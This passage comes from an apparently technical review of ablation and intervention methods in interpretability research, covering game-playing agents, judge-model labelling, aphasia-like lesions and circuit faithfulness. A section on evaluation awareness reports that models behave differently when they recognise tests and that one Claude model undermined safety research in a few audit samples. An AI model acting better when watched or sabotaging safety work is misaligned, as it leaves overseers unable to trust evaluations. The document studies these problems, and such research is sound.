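| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% | 0.05% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% | 0.05% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| All failures | 0.73% | 13.05% | 6.09% | 32.35% |

The return depends only on the last row. It shows that the buzzsaw edit did about twice as much damage as the enemy edit, but not that the two edits affected different abilities. The separate counts do show this, since the buzzsaw edit made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and hardly changed the other counts.

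The enemy edit was less precise. Failures caused by enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97, far more than chance would produce. The researchers still describe both edits as targeted, noting that enemies can change direction. An agent that fails to detect an enemy coming from the right may collide with it just after it turns around. The increase could also mean that the direction used in the edit responds to enemies in general. Recording which way each enemy was moving a few steps before the collision would help separate these explanations.

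Making the buzzsaws invisible simulates complete blindness to them. The agent then failed at buzzsaws on only about a third of the levels, presumably because many levels can be finished without seeing one. The edit raised these failures from 0.37% to 12.76%, a rise of 12.4 points, compared with 31.8 points for invisible buzzsaws. By this measure the edit made the agent about 39% blind to buzzsaws, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting them. Without this comparison, the edit's effect could easily be mistaken for complete blindness.

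Mini and colleagues made a similar comparison in their mazes. They calculated how the presence of cheese changed the activations and subtracted that change while the agent was navigating. In many mazes, this had the same effect on the agent's actions as removing the cheese, but in a few it did not. Removing an object from the environment lets researchers predict how an agent should behave if an ablation removes only the information about that object.

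Failure counts are less reliable when failures are common, because a failure usually ends the episode. An agent that dies at a buzzsaw never reaches the enemies further on, which may partly explain why failures at enemies fell when the buzzsaws were invisible. An ablation that causes many early failures could therefore hide damage to an ability that the agent needs later.

Measuring rare failures also takes many episodes, since a rate of 0.16% is only 16 failures in 10,000 levels. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) removes connections from a policy network and then, instead of sampling episodes, uses model checking, which calculates exact probabilities from a mathematical model of the environment. Model checking can measure safety properties that aren't reflected in the reward, such as the probability of ever entering a forbidden state.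 It needs a complete model of the environment that is small enough to analyse, which rules out most video games.

### Which goal the agent pursues

An ablation may change where an agent goes without impairing its ability to act. A 2026 experiment showed this in Heist, a maze game in which an agent collects three keys and then a gem. Strongly negative activations in the network marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. Researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put one object at the end of each arm. The original agent went for the blue key first in about 93% of runs.

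The researchers then zeroed the activations in the parts of the network's internal map that corresponded to certain arms of the maze. The maze didn't change, and the agent could still walk anywhere, but in every test it avoided those arms and went to the object in the remaining one. In one example, it went to the green key instead of the blue one.

The agent may have gone to a different key because the ablation removed the information that the object was a blue key, or because it removed the signal that this arm was worth visiting. To test this, the researchers shuffled the objects among the arms. The agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whichever objects were in them, which supports the second explanation. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect. The evidence comes mostly from one small network at one point in its training, so other agents may mark their goals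 differently.

An agent can also reach the same goal by another route. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built Sokoban levels with a short and a long solution route. Their agent normally took the short one. They identified activation patterns that represented its planned moves, then added patterns that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. Like the cheese signals, these edits add information instead of removing it.

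Bush and colleagues counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For choices about the agent's own path, the edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in about 30%, though this varied widely between patterns. For choices about a box's path, the edits succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. The contrast was clearest in the third layer, where random patterns succeeded in only 4%. Every success counts as a solved level, so the solve rate would have shown no effect in the cases where the edit worked as intended.

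The channels that matter most for solve rate can also differ from those that matter most for single actions. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) sorted the 96 channels of a similar Sokoban agent into 59 that seemed to store planned paths and 37 that did not. They then erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current observation and the rest of its activity. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Ablating 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while ablating the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%, so the number of channels ablated does not fully explain the difference.

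However, the 37 other channels include eight that represent the agent's next action. When the researchers edited these channels to force a different move, the agent made one in about 99% of 10,000 tested steps. Editing the channels for the agent's own planned path worked only 53% of the time, partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The next-action channels therefore look like the most important in the network when measured by their effect on single actions, even though they belong to the group that matters least for solve rate.

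The two experiments used different interventions, which explains most of the conflict. The next-action channels almost completely control the current move, but the network recomputes their contents at every step, so erasing their memory does little harm. The path channels hold plans that the agent needs many steps later, and it can't easily rebuild a lost plan from the current observation. A test of single actions would miss most of that loss if the next move were obvious, and the damage would appear only when the agent had to finish the puzzle.

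## The text that language models write

An ablation can change a language model's replies in ways that no answer key covers. The model might wander off the subject, repeat itself or invent facts. To measure such changes, researchers sort the replies into categories and count how often each occurs with and without the ablation. A single grade, such as an MT-Bench score for a compressed model, can show that replies got worse but not how they got worse.

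### From replies to rates

Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head keeps a model on topic. The researcher first writes down the categories (on topic, off topic, incoherent), with a rule and an example for each. The original model and a copy with the head ablated then answer the same 200 prompts. The researcher shuffles the 400 replies, removes anything that shows which model wrote them, and gives them to people or to a judge model, which is another language model instructed to apply the rules. If 10 of the original model's replies and 40 of the ablated model's are off topic, the off-topic rate has risen from 5% to 20%. Because the prompts were the same, the researcher can also count how many replies changed category in each direction.

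Before trusting these rates, the researcher needs to check that two labellers give the same reply the same label. Raw agreement can be misleading when one category is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a judge model each label 90% of the replies "on topic", and they agree on 90% of all replies. Two labellers who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$. Kappa is therefore only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

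In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked models whether they had meant an earlier reply, then coded more than 270,000 answers by whether the model disowned the reply. GPT-4.1 labelled 3,000 answers to each of two versions of the question, and small classifiers trained on those labels coded the rest. The classifiers agreed with GPT-4.1 on 94.2% and 95.8% of held-out answers, but they may have learned its mistakes, so the researchers also compared the classifiers' labels with human labels. When a model disowned the reply, a judge model sorted its stated reason into one of eight categories, which the researchers had drawn up after reading a sample.

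Broad categories such as "refusal" can hide some effects of ablation. Ablation can change the kind of refusal a model gives as well as how often it refuses, for instance by turning formal refusals into deflections, as Khindkar and Povarova found in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026).

### The name shortcut

Some behaviors are easy to count without a judge. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied one such behavior in Laya, a model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several options. Laya generates no text, so the researchers only had to record which option it picked.

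Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description. The description is meant to define the option, but the model often chooses by the name. To show this, Khan and colleagues moved each name to the next option's description. Suppose a customer complains about being charged twice, and the options are "billing: questions about payments", "technical: faults in the product" and "other: anything else". After the move, the options are "other: questions about payments", "billing: faults in the product" and "technical: anything else". The right answer is now "other", and a model that picks "billing" is following the name. The name-shortcut rate is the share of questions on which the model does this.

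Khan and colleagues mainly studied a version of Laya they had trained further. On 951 questions with moved names, it followed the name 58.8% of the time and the description 33.1% of the time. With the original names, it answered 86.4% of the questions correctly. That accuracy can't reveal the shortcut, because the right name and the right description belong to the same option. Deleting every description lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points.

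They then ablated each of the model's 448 attention heads in turn, replacing its output with an average, and ranked the heads by how much each favored the option with the right name. They ranked the heads on two groups of questions and measured the shortcut on two others. The table shows the results of ablating the top-ranked heads together, with random heads for comparison. The accuracy figures are for the original names.

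| Heads ablated | Shortcut, top-ranked heads | Shortcut, random heads | Accuracy, top-ranked heads | Accuracy, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 1 | 70.6% | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 72.7% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 66.2% | 72.6% | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
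| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 85.2% |

Ablating the top 20 heads lowered the shortcut rate by 10 points and accuracy by about 3. The smaller effects are uncertain because only 160 questions had moved names and ablating three heads appeared to do less than ablating one. Ablating 40 heads lowered the shortcut rate much further, but it also lowered accuracy by nearly 16 points.

The shortcut rate was lowest with 80 heads ablated, at 29.4%, but this is close to what guessing would give. Half of the questions had five options and half had three, so a model that guessed would pick the option with the right name about 27% of the time. The ablated model wasn't guessing entirely, since its accuracy with the original names was still above chance, but it had probably lost much of its ability to tell the options apart rather than learned to ignore their names. Two other ways of moving the names gave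 shortcut rates of 4.1% and 31.2% for the same ablated model, perhaps because it now favored certain options whatever their names.

The model scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. In a more precise intervention, Khan and colleagues blocked the attention from each marker to its option's name in four middle layers. The shortcut rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%, and the share of answers that followed the description rose from 23.1% to 77.5%. The model had switched from names to descriptions, but its accuracy on the ordinary test, which uses the original names, only fell from 90.3% to 90.0%.

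The shortcut rate and accuracy are therefore much more informative together than alone. The choice of accuracy test also matters, because a model that looks unharmed on MMLU can still do worse on harder reasoning tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that ablation typically reduced scores on such tests by 5% to 30% of their original value.

### Errors compared with aphasia

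Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. Its types differ in the errors people make. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and sentences are short, while in Wernicke's aphasia, speech flows but often makes little sense. In several recent studies, researchers damaged language models and compared the models' errors with these clinical profiles.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models of about a billion parameters each. Each time, they chose one weight matrix in the attention or feedforward block of one layer and set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its weights to zero. Each damaged model then answered 20 prompts that tested whether it could write connected text, understand words and sentences, and repeat phrases.

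A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each of 21 symptoms as present or absent in every reply. The symptoms came from a test for written text that was based on a clinical test of aphasia. Earlier work had compared the judge's labels with experts' labels on 561 texts. The judge also marked 6,000 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a research collection, with 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

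Replies showed at least one symptom almost as often after damage to attention (56.8%) as after damage to feedforward blocks (59.4%). The kinds of symptom differed more consistently. Feedforward damage led to more replies with unclear meaning, stock phrases or departures from the subject, while attention damage disrupted fluency and word forms more. No single difference was large (feedforward damage exceeded attention damage by at most 2.2 percentage points on any symptom), but the pattern recurred in all five models. The differences were larger when the researchers zeroed a whole matrix.

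The errors also depended on which layers were damaged. Errors of meaning and grammar were most common after damage to early layers, and problems with fluency peaked when the damage was a little past the middle. Damage in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect on the symptoms. These results came from small models, and damaging a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters produced no detectable symptoms.

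The comparison with people gave a much less human picture than the word "aphasia" suggests.

| Symptom | Human transcripts | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Both columns include some text from undamaged speakers or models, so neither gives the rates for damaged ones alone. The symptoms also combined differently in human and model texts. In a subset that experts had labelled, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted a classic syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

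Other studies report closer matches. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) found that disturbing components linked to Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia caused more systematic, aphasia-like decline than disturbing the same number of random components. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) found that particular lesions to a picture-naming model reproduced the full error profiles of individual stroke survivors, except that the model rarely substituted a similar-sounding word, an error that dominates some patients' profiles.

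These results don't contradict Roll and colleagues, who also found that some lesions resembled certain types of aphasia more than others. Searching many lesions for the one closest to a patient will usually produce a fairly good match, so the match is more convincing if it also holds on new pictures. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes the parallels between models and people as contested. It uses aphasia types to sort model failures without assuming that the model has counterparts of particular brain areas, which is probably the safest way to use them.

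### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on this problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document released with the model. Anthropic weakened internal representations associated with being tested and checked whether the model behaved worse. This is steering rather than ablation, because it pushes activations away from a direction without necessarily removing the information. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding that the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful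 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), while other effects were limited.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, the same two behaviors increased, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview showed less misaligned behavior than Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

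Anthropic measured the Opus 4.6 changes with an automated behavioral audit, in which AI investigators put the model through simulated scenarios. A later version of the audit, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, used about 2,100 scenarios. Two investigator models each went through them once, and each kind of behavior received a score of up to ten.

The audit reports average scores, which combine how often a behavior occurs with how serious it is. Like average loss, these averages can hide a large change in a few cases, so the share of investigations that score above a fixed threshold would be worth reporting too.

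Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than its tests suggest. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case suppression removes a safeguard that would also work outside tests. Mowshowitz says the second explanation shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to check whether the same representations are active during real attempts at misuse. If they are, that explanation becomes more likely.

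It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested the steering removed. By Mowshowitz's account, the model less often mentioned being tested, but its unstated awareness changed much less, at least by some measures. Counting mentions can therefore miss much of a model's awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the model mentioned a possible test in 9.8% of its runs in one evaluation. Yet when asked directly to compare pairs, it distinguished real usage data from artificial copies 95% of the time.

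*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes awareness easier to count by studying a model that produces a marker in its output when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero, while steering its activations was less effective. If steering is also less effective in Anthropic's models, the modest effects of suppressing their awareness may be partly due to incomplete suppression. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that awareness had so far affected behavior only modestly.

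### Judge errors

Suppose a judge correctly flags a share $s$ of the replies that belong to a category and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. If the true rate is $r$, the judge reports

$$r_{\text{reported}}=s\,r+f\,(1-r).$$

When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by $s-f$, where $s$ is the rate at which the judge flags true cases and $f$ is the rate at which it flags false ones. The ablation's effect then looks too small, but it has the right sign as long as $s > f$.

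The problem is more serious when the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the text. Suppose 10% of each model's replies are truly off topic, and the judge catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the original model's on-topic replies but 8% of the ablated model's, perhaps because the ablated model writes more clumsily, the measured off-topic rates will be 10.8% and 16.2%. The ablation will appear to have made the model go off topic more often, even though the true rate is the same.

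The researcher can correct this by having people label a random sample of text from each model. This gives $s$ and $f$ for each model, from which the true rate can be recovered as $(r_{\text{reported}}-f)/(s-f)$. For the ablated model that is $(0.162-0.08)/(0.9-0.08)$, or 10%. Checking the judge only on the original model's text would leave the false difference in place.

A second judge helps most when it differs from the first. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that judges from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Roll and colleagues repeated their scoring with another company-trained model, Gemma 4, and with simple rules that used no language model. The broad contrast between attention and feedforward damage remained, but the results for individual symptoms depended on the scorer. (Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the simple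 rules are probably the more independent check.)

Judges should also not know who wrote a reply. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 transcripts of bad behavior and varied only the stated author. The model scored them about 0.1 points out of ten more leniently when told that another Claude model had written them. The bias is tiny, but hiding the author takes almost no effort.

### Categories chosen after reading the replies

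Reading the replies is a good way to find unexpected changes. But if a researcher notices a striking difference, invents a category for it and then counts that category in the same replies, the result may only reflect chance, because even two sets of replies from the same model will differ in some way.

Testing a long list of fixed categories can also produce a false finding, just as the worst-hit of many image classes can look damaged by chance. With 21 independent symptoms, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 66%. Roll and colleagues reduced this risk by testing the whole symptom profile at once. They took the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of symptom rates and compared it with what would be expected by chance.

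For new categories, the simplest solution is to split the prompts, write the rules after reading the replies to one half, and count the categories only in the replies to the other half. It also helps to write down the expected result beforehand. Khan and colleagues did so before each of their experiments, and nine of the twelve predictions they could score were wrong. For example, they expected the model to read the names in the first third of its layers, but found that it did so in the middle. Without the written predictions, the final account might have looked like what they had expected all along.

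### Sampling noise

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the original model can give different replies to the same prompt. If a behavior has a true rate $p$ in both models, and each gives one independent reply to each of $n$ similar prompts, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a rate of 20% and 200 prompts per condition, the standard error of the difference between two rates is 4 percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 25% would be weak evidence that the ablation had an effect.

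Researchers can reduce the noise by taking several replies per prompt, though adding the same number of new prompts helps more. Yamaguchi and colleagues took up to 25 replies per prompt from models that write out their reasoning before answering, generating five pieces of reasoning and then five answers from each. Answers that followed the same reasoning varied much less than answers to the same prompt in general, so 25 replies can amount to only a few independent observations. Researchers can account for this when calculating uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, with all their replies, rather than single replies.

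Measuring changes in rare behaviors takes far more text. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 5 continued to undermine safety research in 2 of 1,482 samples where the transcript already showed it doing so. If the count rose to 4 after an ablation, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In their main experiments, Roll and colleagues always chose the most probable token, which removes the randomness. But this gives only one reply per prompt, which may not be typical, and it can encourage repetition loops. In a smaller test, they used random sampling with a repetition penalty. The profiles after feedforward damage stayed broadly similar, but the rates of repetition-related symptoms changed.

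### Incoherent replies

An ablation that badly damages a model's language will change the rate of almost any behavior. Suppose the original model gives unrequested advice in 30 of 100 replies. After an ablation, 50 replies are gibberish and 15 of the other 50 contain advice. The overall rate has fallen from 30% to 15%, but it is still 30% among the replies that make sense, so the ablated component may have nothing to do with giving advice.

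Incoherent text can also add false behaviors. In one example from Roll and colleagues, a damaged model wrote a string of disconnected words and fragments, and the judge marked this one breakdown as four symptoms: jargon, invented words, unclear meaning and being off topic. To check whether such failures explained their main result, the researchers removed the repetition, stock-phrase and off-topic symptoms from the analysis, and the difference between attention and feedforward damage remained.

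The usual remedy is to label incoherent replies as a separate category before applying any other label. The researcher reports the rate of incoherent replies, then compares the remaining categories among coherent ones. This comparison can be skewed because the ablated model may stay coherent mainly on easy prompts, where the behavior was always less common. The comparison is fairer if it includes only prompts that both models answered coherently. If few such prompts remain, weakening the intervention or ablating fewer components will probably be more informative than using finer labels.

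## Replacement values and control ablations

A researcher has to rule out the replacement value as the cause of an ablation's effect before attributing that effect to the ablated component. The researcher also has to check that ablating other components wouldn't have the same effect.

### What a replacement value removes and adds

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model: deletion, which removes the component's information about the current input, and spoofing, which adds false information. In spoofing, the replacement value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may clash with the outputs of other components and put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

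Suppose a component outputs 12 when a sentence needs the verb "are" and 8 when it needs "is". Later layers turn this output $a$ into a logit difference of $2(a-10)$ in favor of "are", so the original model gives the right verb a probability of 98%. Three-quarters of the test sentences need "are".

| Replacement value | Logit difference | Average KL from the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
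| Zero | −20 | 14.7 nats | 25% |
| Resampled (12 or 8) | 4 or −4 | 1.45 nats | 62.5% |
| Mean (11) | 2 | 0.55 nats | 75% |
| Optimised constant (about 10.5) | about 1 | 0.48 nats | 75% |

None of these values depends on the current sentence, so all four ablations delete the same information. They differ only in spoofing. Zero is far below anything the component normally outputs, and it affects later layers as overwhelming evidence for "is" would. A resampled value is always realistic, but 37.5% of the time it comes from the other kind of sentence and makes the model give the wrong verb a high probability. The mean does much better, though it makes the model give "are" a probability of 88% when only 75% of the sentences need it. The component also never outputs the mean. This does no harm here because the later layers respond smoothly, but it might in a real network.

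Li and Janson propose using the constant that keeps the ablated model as close as possible to the original:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X;a),\,M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the original model's prediction on input $X$, $M(X;a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as KL divergence. Among replacements that carry no information about the input, $a^*$ gives the lowest average loss. Drawing replacement values at random can't do better, because the resulting loss is the average of the losses for those values, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Since the optimal constant deletes as much information about the input as any of these replacements, Li and Janson attribute any loss above this minimum to spoofing.

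By that standard, spoofing accounts for most of the loss that the usual ablations measure. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feedforward blocks of GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The choice of ablation also changed which components looked most important. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from patching in activations from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

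The optimal constant can still slightly distort the computation in later layers, as Li and Janson acknowledge. A constant fitted to a task can also have the opposite effect and help the model do the task. In the verb example, 10.5 reflects that "are" is the more common answer. One such constant can't help much, but if a researcher fits constants for hundreds of ablated components, the constants together might do part of the task. Fitting constants around a random set of components of the same size would show how much the constants contribute.

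The replacement value matters less when a component's typical output is close to zero. Roll and colleagues damaged language models by zeroing weights and got nearly the same results when they replaced the weights with their overall mean, because that mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. When replacement values are random, comparing two conditions requires the same values in both. Gong and colleagues drew one value per attention head and used it both before and after removing the main heads, so that a new random draw couldn't account for the difference.

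### Testing a circuit by ablating everything else

Researchers often test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model. If the circuit does the task, most of the original performance should remain. They call the fraction that remains the circuit's faithfulness.

Zero can be the most lenient replacement value in this kind of test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that 33% of predictions survived when everything outside a circuit was set to zero, compared with 3% when everything outside the same circuit was replaced with resampled values. Zeroing everything outside the circuit can cause the same overshoot that Conmy and colleagues saw with the logit difference, because it also removes the components that oppose the predicted token.

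*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) varied several such choices for the best-known circuit, which earlier researchers had found by hand for the "John and Mary" task. The paper measured the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. The original evaluation, which used mean replacement values and kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, had given 87%.

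Resampling gave lower scores than using the mean, and ignoring token positions also lowered the score. The score rose steadily as the mean was calculated from more sentences. Miller and colleagues also ablated single connections, or edges, instead of whole components, or nodes. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. The circuit was originally defined as a set of edges at particular positions, so an edge-level test that respects those positions best matches the original hypothesis. That test gave a median score well over 100%, while some other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

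The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Percentages can become very large on prompts where the full model has almost no preference, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. They also found that the circuit matched the full model on average but not on many single prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average.

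Some of these disagreements have no right answer, because the replacement value helps to define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so its true workings were known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one resampled from another input therefore keeps that information intact and makes the edge look unnecessary, while replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the edge look essential.

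Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to test three circuit-finding algorithms, including ACDC. None scored perfectly, because the algorithms used resampling while the answer key listed the edges that matter under zero ablation. All three scored perfectly once Miller and colleagues changed the key to list the edges that matter under resampling and made every algorithm work on edges.

Mean and resampled values similarly preserve whatever stays constant across the chosen inputs. On the "John and Mary" task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero for researchers who want the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, and the mean for those who take that as given. This is sensible, though zero is a crude choice for the first purpose because it tends to spoof. A score such as 87% means little unless the researcher also states the replacement value,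 the inputs it came from and the parts of the model it replaced.

### Necessity and specificity

Ablating almost any large set of components does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a control ablation, a random set of components from outside the circuit with the same number of each kind. They define

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{control ablated}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}.$$

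A high necessity shows that the circuit matters more than random components, but the circuit might matter equally for every task. To test this, Li and Subramani also ablate circuits that belong to other tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit. With $n$ tasks,

$$\text{specificity gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

The table below gives made-up accuracy drops, in percentage points, for two models that each score 90% on addition and 90% on choosing a name.

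| Components ablated | Model 1, addition | Model 1, names | Model 2, addition | Model 2, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition circuit | 60 | 5 | 60 | 52 |
| Name circuit | 4 | 55 | 57 | 55 |
| Random control | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Necessity of the task's own circuit | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Specificity gap | 56 | 50 | 3 | 3 |

The necessity scores are identical, so a researcher who used only random controls would reach the same conclusion about both models. But Model 1 shows a double dissociation: ablating either circuit damages that circuit's task and largely spares the other. Model 2 shows no dissociation, so its two circuits probably consist mostly of the same components, or of components that both tasks need.

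If the researcher had ablated only Model 1's addition circuit, the contrast between 60 and 5 might mean that almost any serious damage disrupts addition. Ablating the name circuit rules this out, because it seriously damages name choice but barely affects addition.

### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani applied both formulas to five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, choosing a name, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components that seemed to matter most. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these selections, and tested the circuit on 200 other examples.

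Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so two methods were used to estimate the effects from gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each component. EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the original prompt and an altered one, while RelP uses a single gradient calculated with modified rules. Each method was run twice, once with whole attention heads and feedforward blocks as the components and once with single neurons within the feedforward blocks.

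| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. By this measure, circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples, but ablating one hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on its own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but they covered only a small part of what the model seemed to use on any one example.

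The gap of 0.7 points is less surprising given that the EAP-IG circuits contained more than half of each model's feedforward blocks, since zeroing so many would ruin most abilities. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit included all 28 blocks, so none were left for a matching control. RelP selected fewer blocks, but its average gap of 5.4 points combines gaps of about 13 points in two Gemma models with gaps near zero in the other three. Whether circuits of heads and blocks are specific may therefore depend on the model as well as the method.

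Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that one task's circuit didn't share with another's. Ablating these usually damaged other tasks as much as the circuit's own task, which is better evidence of low specificity because fewer components were ablated. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

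The neuron results also have an exception, since ablating the name task's neuron circuit left accuracy on that task unchanged. In a related test on Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani ablated directions in activation space that a second network had learned to identify. Ablating the 256 directions that most examples of the name task shared left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the most important directions for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared directions represent the sentence template, while the directions that select the name vary from one example to the next. This may explain the neuron result, because a circuit built from what most examples have in common can miss the part that produces the answer.

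These conclusions also hold when mean ablation is used instead of zero ablation, with average gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

### Choosing a fair control

A control that ablates the same number of components may do far less general damage than the ablation it is meant to match. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) has this problem. It tested whether ablating a core set of parameters made a language model's activations worse at predicting human brain activity. The ablation made the predictions worse, but it also severely damaged the model's language ability. That damage could explain part of the result, even though the study included a random control.

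The study recommends varying how much is ablated and adding controls that cause equal overall damage. Suppose ablating ten chosen heads raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.5, while ablating ten random heads raises it by 0.05. If it takes 40 random heads to raise the loss by 0.5, those 40 are the better comparison for any claim about a particular ability. If ablating them harms that ability just as much, the ten chosen heads are important to the model in general, but there is no evidence that they have a special role in that ability.

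Random controls also vary. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, the results of removing six random layers differed widely between trials because some sets included critical early layers. With only three to five trials per condition, one such set can dominate the average. Reporting every trial, or drawing the random layers from similar depths, would make the comparison more trustworthy.

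### When no single ablation has an effect

Even with a good replacement value and a fair control, ablating one component may not reveal its role when several components support the same decision. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching any one of a group of components can change a model's decision even when ablating any one of them does not.

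The proof uses a simplified network that chooses between two rules, A and B, according to the sign of a score. The score is a fixed part plus one contribution $c_i$ from each component. Patching component $i$ from an input $x_A$, where the network uses rule A, into an input $x_B$, where it uses rule B, changes the score by

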